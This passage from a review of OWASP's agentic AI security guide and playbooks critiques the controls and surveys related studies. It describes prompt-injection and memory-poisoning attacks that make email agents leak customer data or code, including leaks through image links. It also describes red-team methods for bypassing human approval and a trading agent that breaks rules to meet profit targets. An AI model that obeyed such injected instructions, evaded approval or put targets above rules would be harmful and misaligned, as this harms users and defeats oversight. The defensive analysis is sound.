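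The copies also take the place of controls that Playbook 5 needs. Its step for identifying human manipulation has only two controls, and both look for changes in the agent's goals, not at what the agent tells the user. In the invoice fraud, where the copilot shows an employee the attacker's bank details, the more useful controls are filtering manipulated responses and flagging attempts to influence people, which are both in Playbook 1. The threat table has another good control, limiting the agent's ability to print links, but no playbook includes it. A team worried about manipulation should therefore also read Playbook 1 and the threat table's entry for T15.

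The labels on the steps are unreliable too. Playbook 3 labels user approval for sensitive tools and human checks on powerful AI-written code as reactive, although both happen before the action and can prevent it. It also labels a cap on simultaneous changes to a system as detective, and Playbook 2 labels the log of memory access as proactive. A team that scheduled the proactive steps for this quarter and the reactive steps for the next would leave its payment tools without human approval for three months.

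Sotiropoulos uses a simpler scheme, with one slide that sorts 19 pieces of advice into dos and don'ts under "Prevent" and "Detect". The slide is far easier to absorb than 105 controls, and the don'ts are blunt enough to use in a design review ("Don't run agents without telemetry"). But it has no category for response, so it omits rollback and isolating a rogue agent. It also puts rate limits under "Detect", although they limit damage rather than detect it. A control that both detects and blocks is hard to place in any scheme, and a team could avoid the problem by noting whether each control acts before, during or after an attack.

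The slide advises teams to "harden inputs" by cleaning up prompts and filtering what reaches the agent, which the playbooks largely omit. No playbook has a control for scanning incoming material before the agent reads it, although most of the copilot attacks begin with such material. The closest is a line in Playbook 2 about keeping an agent from basing decisions on low-trust inputs, but a team whose agent has no stored memory would skip that playbook. OWASP leaves general language-model protections to its other guides, so the playbooks don't cover the first stage of the calendar leak.

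Playbook 1's controls mainly detect changes, such as shifts in behavior or repeated attempts to adopt new goals. They suit an agent that an attacker has redirected better than a misaligned agent (T7) that has behaved badly from the start. In one of the guide's scenarios, a stock-trading agent makes unauthorised trades because it puts profit targets ahead of the rules. If it has done so since its first day, comparing its current and past behavior will reveal nothing wrong. Monitoring the agent against its defined role, which Playbook 1 also recommends, would work better, provided the role includes the trading rules.

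OWASP's threat table lists four mitigations for T7 that Playbook 1 lacks: training models to refuse harmful tasks, human confirmation of high-risk actions, tests of truthfulness, and red teaming that looks for mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its output. Playbook 3 fills part of the gap with its approval rule and with red teaming, though only against poisoned components. Refusal training may be missing because most companies get their models from a supplier and cannot easily retrain them. But almost any team can ask a person to confirm an unusual trade, or test beforehand whether the agent will break a rule to meet its target.

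## How the guidance has been used and tested, 2025 to 2026

Many organisations cite OWASP's guide, but public accounts of anyone working through its decision path or playbooks are hard to find. Some companies may use them without publishing the results, since a finished threat model would show an attacker where a system is weak. The public record consists mostly of citations, a few frameworks that borrow the guide's threats, and research on individual controls.

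### Who cites the guide

In December 2025, Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that Microsoft's work on agent failures refers to the guide, and that products and cloud companies, including Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, now "reference or embed" it.

Microsoft refers to OWASP's guide only briefly. In April 2025 its AI Red Team released *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a whitepaper on the ways agents fail. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents it as a continuation of the team's work since 2019. In the whitepaper, Bryan, Severi and colleagues list OWASP's guide among 13 pieces of related work that influenced them. They drew their categories from interviews with outside developers, tests of existing systems and discussions across Microsoft. They do not apply OWASP's six questions or its playbooks.

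The team revised its taxonomy a year later. Microsoft's announcement, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), does not mention OWASP. However, according to Microsoft, Pete Bryan and Daniel Jones of the red team served on OWASP's expert review board, so agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were independent.

OWASP does not name the AWS product or document it means, so that claim is unverified. In its press release for the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, OWASP (2025) quotes an AWS security manager who says the company is pleased to contribute, but the quote is about the Top 10, not the guide. Two more of OWASP's adoption claims concern other documents. NVIDIA cites the initiative's guide to multi-agent systems, and the web-hosting company GoDaddy has built a naming service for agents from a separate OWASP proposal.

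Researchers mostly cite OWASP in passing. *ADR* (2026), which describes a system for detecting attacks on companies' agents, lists 17 attack techniques and cites OWASP for one of them, exhausting an agent's resources. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) is more useful because it compares the guide with other frameworks. It rates the guide as strong on agent-specific threats, thinner on governance and process, and best suited to security hardening. The paper promotes a rival governance framework, but its assessment fits the guide, which doesn't say who should be responsible for a control.

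### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

Much of the public support for OWASP's work on agents is for the Top 10, the short list it released alongside version 1.1 of the guide. More than 100 people contributed to the Top 10, and OWASP's press release lists the guide as one of several companion documents to it. A team could use the Top 10 to explain the subject to managers and the guide to examine a particular agent.

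The two use different numbers for similar things. The matches below go by subject and are not OWASP's official cross-references:

| Top 10 entry | Closest threats in the guide |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Goal manipulation (T6) |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Tool misuse (T2) |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Privilege compromise (T3), impersonation (T9) |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Supply chain compromise (T17) |
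| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Code attacks (T11) |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Memory poisoning (T1) |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | False messages (T12), protocol abuse (T16) |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Cascading hallucination (T5) |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Overwhelming the human in the loop (T10), human manipulation (T15) |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Rogue agents (T13), misaligned behavior (T7) |

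Resource overload (T4), human attacks on groups of agents (T14) and, most seriously, untraceability (T8) have no entry of their own.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits OWASP's Top 10 lists with turning scattered research into categories that teams can test. It also criticises them for covering only the most prominent risks, giving little detail on how attacks unfold, and being hard to turn into controls. Cisco was introducing its own framework at the time. The last criticism is fair for a list of ten risks, but the playbooks partly address it.

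### Turning the threats into a procedure

OWASP first extended its threat list in April 2025, with a guide to multi-agent systems. An independent project has since turned the guide into a ten-phase procedure, first released in February 2026 according to the project's *Changelog* (2026). It involves checking each of the seven layers of MAESTRO for OWASP's original 15 threats, then looking for attacks that cross layers.

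The project mainly adds a way to set priorities. The team scores each threat by severity and likelihood, then records the risk that remains after it has chosen controls. A critical threat needs both a preventive and a detective control. A high-rated threat needs one of the two, plus a corrective control that repairs the damage. OWASP's playbooks have no such rule, so a team using them has to decide when it has done enough. The project also supplies forms, a 30-minute version for beginners, and two worked examples: a group of agents that deploys software and a generic agent that looks up information in documents.

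Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, go further from the guide. They argue that OWASP's documents and similar resources mainly describe classes of problems, and that companies still lack a systematic way to trace those problems through a particular system and decide which to fix first. Their method has four stages:

1. The team draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and lists the assets worth protecting.
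2. The system's owner rates the damage if someone steals, corrupts or blocks each asset.
3. The team draws attack trees, which break each bad outcome into the things that must go wrong and the ways each could happen.
4. The team estimates likelihoods and combines them with the damage ratings.

The third stage uses OWASP's guide as one of several catalogues of attack techniques. The decision path and the playbooks are not used at any stage.

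The case study is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, browse the web, send messages and keep memories. Van hamme and colleagues imagine a developer who runs a booking website alone and lets OpenClaw answer customers' emails and query the live database. They derive nine bad outcomes and rate the damage from eight of them as high.

In one of these, a malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions to get other customers' data. The attack succeeds only if the agent obeys the instructions and the data gets out. The method therefore takes the likelihood of the attacker's easiest route to each, and uses the lower of the two for the whole attack. Both are high in OpenClaw's default setup, which gives a risk of 9 on a scale from 1 to 9.

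Next, the researchers consider a sandbox that cuts off network access for the agent's commands. The agent can still leak data by sending email or by hiding it in image links, which the developer's chat app loads automatically. The easiest way to leak data is as easy as before, so the risk stays at 9. It drops to 3 only after adding both a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removes suspicious links from the agent's replies. The likelihood that the agent obeys the email remains high throughout.

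A team that treats Playbook 3 as a checklist could correctly install sandboxing, one of the playbook's main controls, and still gain no protection against this attack. The playbook does not include checking whether another route remains open, a question that an attack tree makes hard to miss.

Another scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid", so customers who have paid lose their bookings too. None of the guide's 17 threats quite fits this mistake. Van hamme and colleagues score the risk at 6, and at 3 if the agent can only read the database. But the agent then could not cancel the unpaid bookings either.

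These scores are expert judgements, and nobody attacked a real OpenClaw installation to test the controls. The ratings are also coarse. The researchers' table rates accidental corruption of the database as moderate damage, but the scenario uses the high rating given to deliberate corruption. With the moderate rating, the risk would start at 4 instead of 6.

### What 65.3% coverage means

OWASP's most favourable result comes from *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), which scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems and ranked OWASP's agentic documents first. The three researchers work with Crew Scaler, an organisation that was still applying for non-profit status, and wrote the paper in response to a request for information from NIST.

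Their scale has three points. A framework scores 1 for a threat if it offers minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. "Coverage" is the share of threats with a score of at least 2. OWASP's 65.3% therefore breaks down as follows:

| Score | Threats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3, direct and specific mitigation | 28 | 14.5% |
| 2, moderate or indirect coverage | 98 | 50.8% |
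| 1, minimal guidance | 67 | 34.7% |

OWASP's average is 1.798, below the minimum of 2 that Nguyen and colleagues expected of a good framework. None of the other 15 frameworks did better. The runners-up, a US Defense Department toolkit and a framework by two Amazon researchers, each reached 62.2%, only six threats fewer than OWASP.

A lead of six threats means little unless we know how reliable the scores are. To build the list of threats, Nguyen and colleagues had a generative AI model work through a long technical description of multi-agent systems and propose about 1,700 threats, which one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed. But they do not say whether people or a model assigned the scores, or whether anyone scored the frameworks a second time to check. They also write in their abstract that no framework covers most of any single category, which cannot be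 right if one framework covers 65.3% of the whole list.

The scores depend partly on the list of threats. The model had to explain how each threat differed from the known risks of a single AI system, so the scores are weak evidence about a lone assistant such as the company copilot. Some of the threats are also highly specialised, and few teams would notice a lack of guidance on, for example, data leaking through one particular planning algorithm.

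The 65.3% is Nguyen and colleagues' score for five OWASP documents combined, not for the playbooks alone. The documents cover threats, the modelling of multi-agent systems, controls for developers and operators, the Top 10, and governance. When Nguyen and colleagues explain OWASP's strengths, they mostly cite controls by their Top 10 numbers. The playbooks alone could not score higher than the five documents combined, and would probably score lower. Even a perfect score would show only that OWASP recommends a specific control for every threat, not that the controls work.

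### Evidence on individual controls

No published study appears to have tested the playbooks as a whole. Researchers could do so by attacking the same agent before and after a team applied them, and measuring how much useful work the agent still did. The available evidence concerns single controls, and much of it shows what happens when a control is missing or weak.

Playbook 2 recommends checking information before an agent saves it. Bryan and colleagues tested an email assistant that had no such check and decided what to remember. They sent it one email with a hidden instruction to forward messages about the company's code to an outsider. They then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten of which concerned code and called for a reply. The assistant leaked four of the ten. In the other six cases, it didn't look in its memory before replying.

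The researchers then told the assistant to consult its memory before every reply, as a developer might do to make it more helpful, and the leak rate rose to more than 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a team that watched only for a general drop in quality would not have noticed the leaks. The experiment makes a good case that memory needs protection. Bryan and colleagues recommend outside approval for new memories and a check on old ones before the agent uses them, much as OWASP does, but they did not test how much protection either measure provides.

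**Human approval.** The evidence here is more worrying because it comes from a year of attacks on agents in actual use. Microsoft reports that its red team bypassed human approval more consistently than any other control. The attackers wore reviewers down with requests, exploited systems in which the model itself decided when to ask for approval, and split harmful actions into small steps that each looked harmless. In several cases, once someone had started the agent, the whole attack ran without further human involvement. Microsoft gives no counts, so how often approval worked is unknown.

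Playbook 5 already addresses the first of these problems by limiting and ranking requests. The third is harder to address with the playbook, because an attack made of small steps may consist entirely of low-risk actions, which need no human approval. Microsoft recommends that fixed rules, not the model, determine when to ask a person. The approval screen should describe the action from the underlying tool call instead of repeating the agent's description, and actions that are hard to undo should face stricter approval. A team that uses Playbook 5 would benefit from adding all three measures.

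**Limits on tools.** The OpenClaw study gives only estimates of how much these limits help. Better numbers exist for marking outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, a control the playbooks largely omit. Nguyen and colleagues cite Microsoft experiments in which this cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. An attacker who knows about a defence may still find a way around it. Van hamme and colleagues conclude from other research that current defences can make such attacks less likely to succeed but cannot eliminate them, so there is reason to limit tools as well.

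In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at the 22 that carried out attacks and released code, data or other materials. Only seven of the 22 tested a defence. Sixteen used a single agent, as did ten of the 11 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) they examined. They warn that these numbers describe their selection and not the whole field, since they left out experiments without public materials.

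Attacks through prompts, memory and tools get the most attention in the selected studies, which helps teams test controls from the first three playbooks. The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel, and 629 security tests. It also measures whether the agent still completes its legitimate tasks, so a team can see how much a restriction interferes with the agent's work. Human oversight, the subject of Playbook 5, gets less attention, although Microsoft's red team succeeded most consistently when attacking it.

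The results do not yet support general advice for Playbook 6, which covers communication between agents. Two of the seven studies that tested a defence used several agents. In one of the attack studies, agents arranged in a chain were especially vulnerable to message tampering. In another, chains were among the arrangements that leaked the least private data. Baek and colleagues see no contradiction, because the two studies gave the attacker different powers and measured different kinds of harm. A team choosing how to connect its agents would have to decide which harm concerns it more.

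Studies are difficult to compare even within one type of attack, because researchers count success differently. Some count an attack as successful if the model produces a forbidden answer, others only if the agent chooses a harmful action or changes something in an outside system. A control that halves "attack success" may therefore mean fewer forbidden answers in one study and less data theft in another. Baek and colleagues recommend reporting these outcomes separately.
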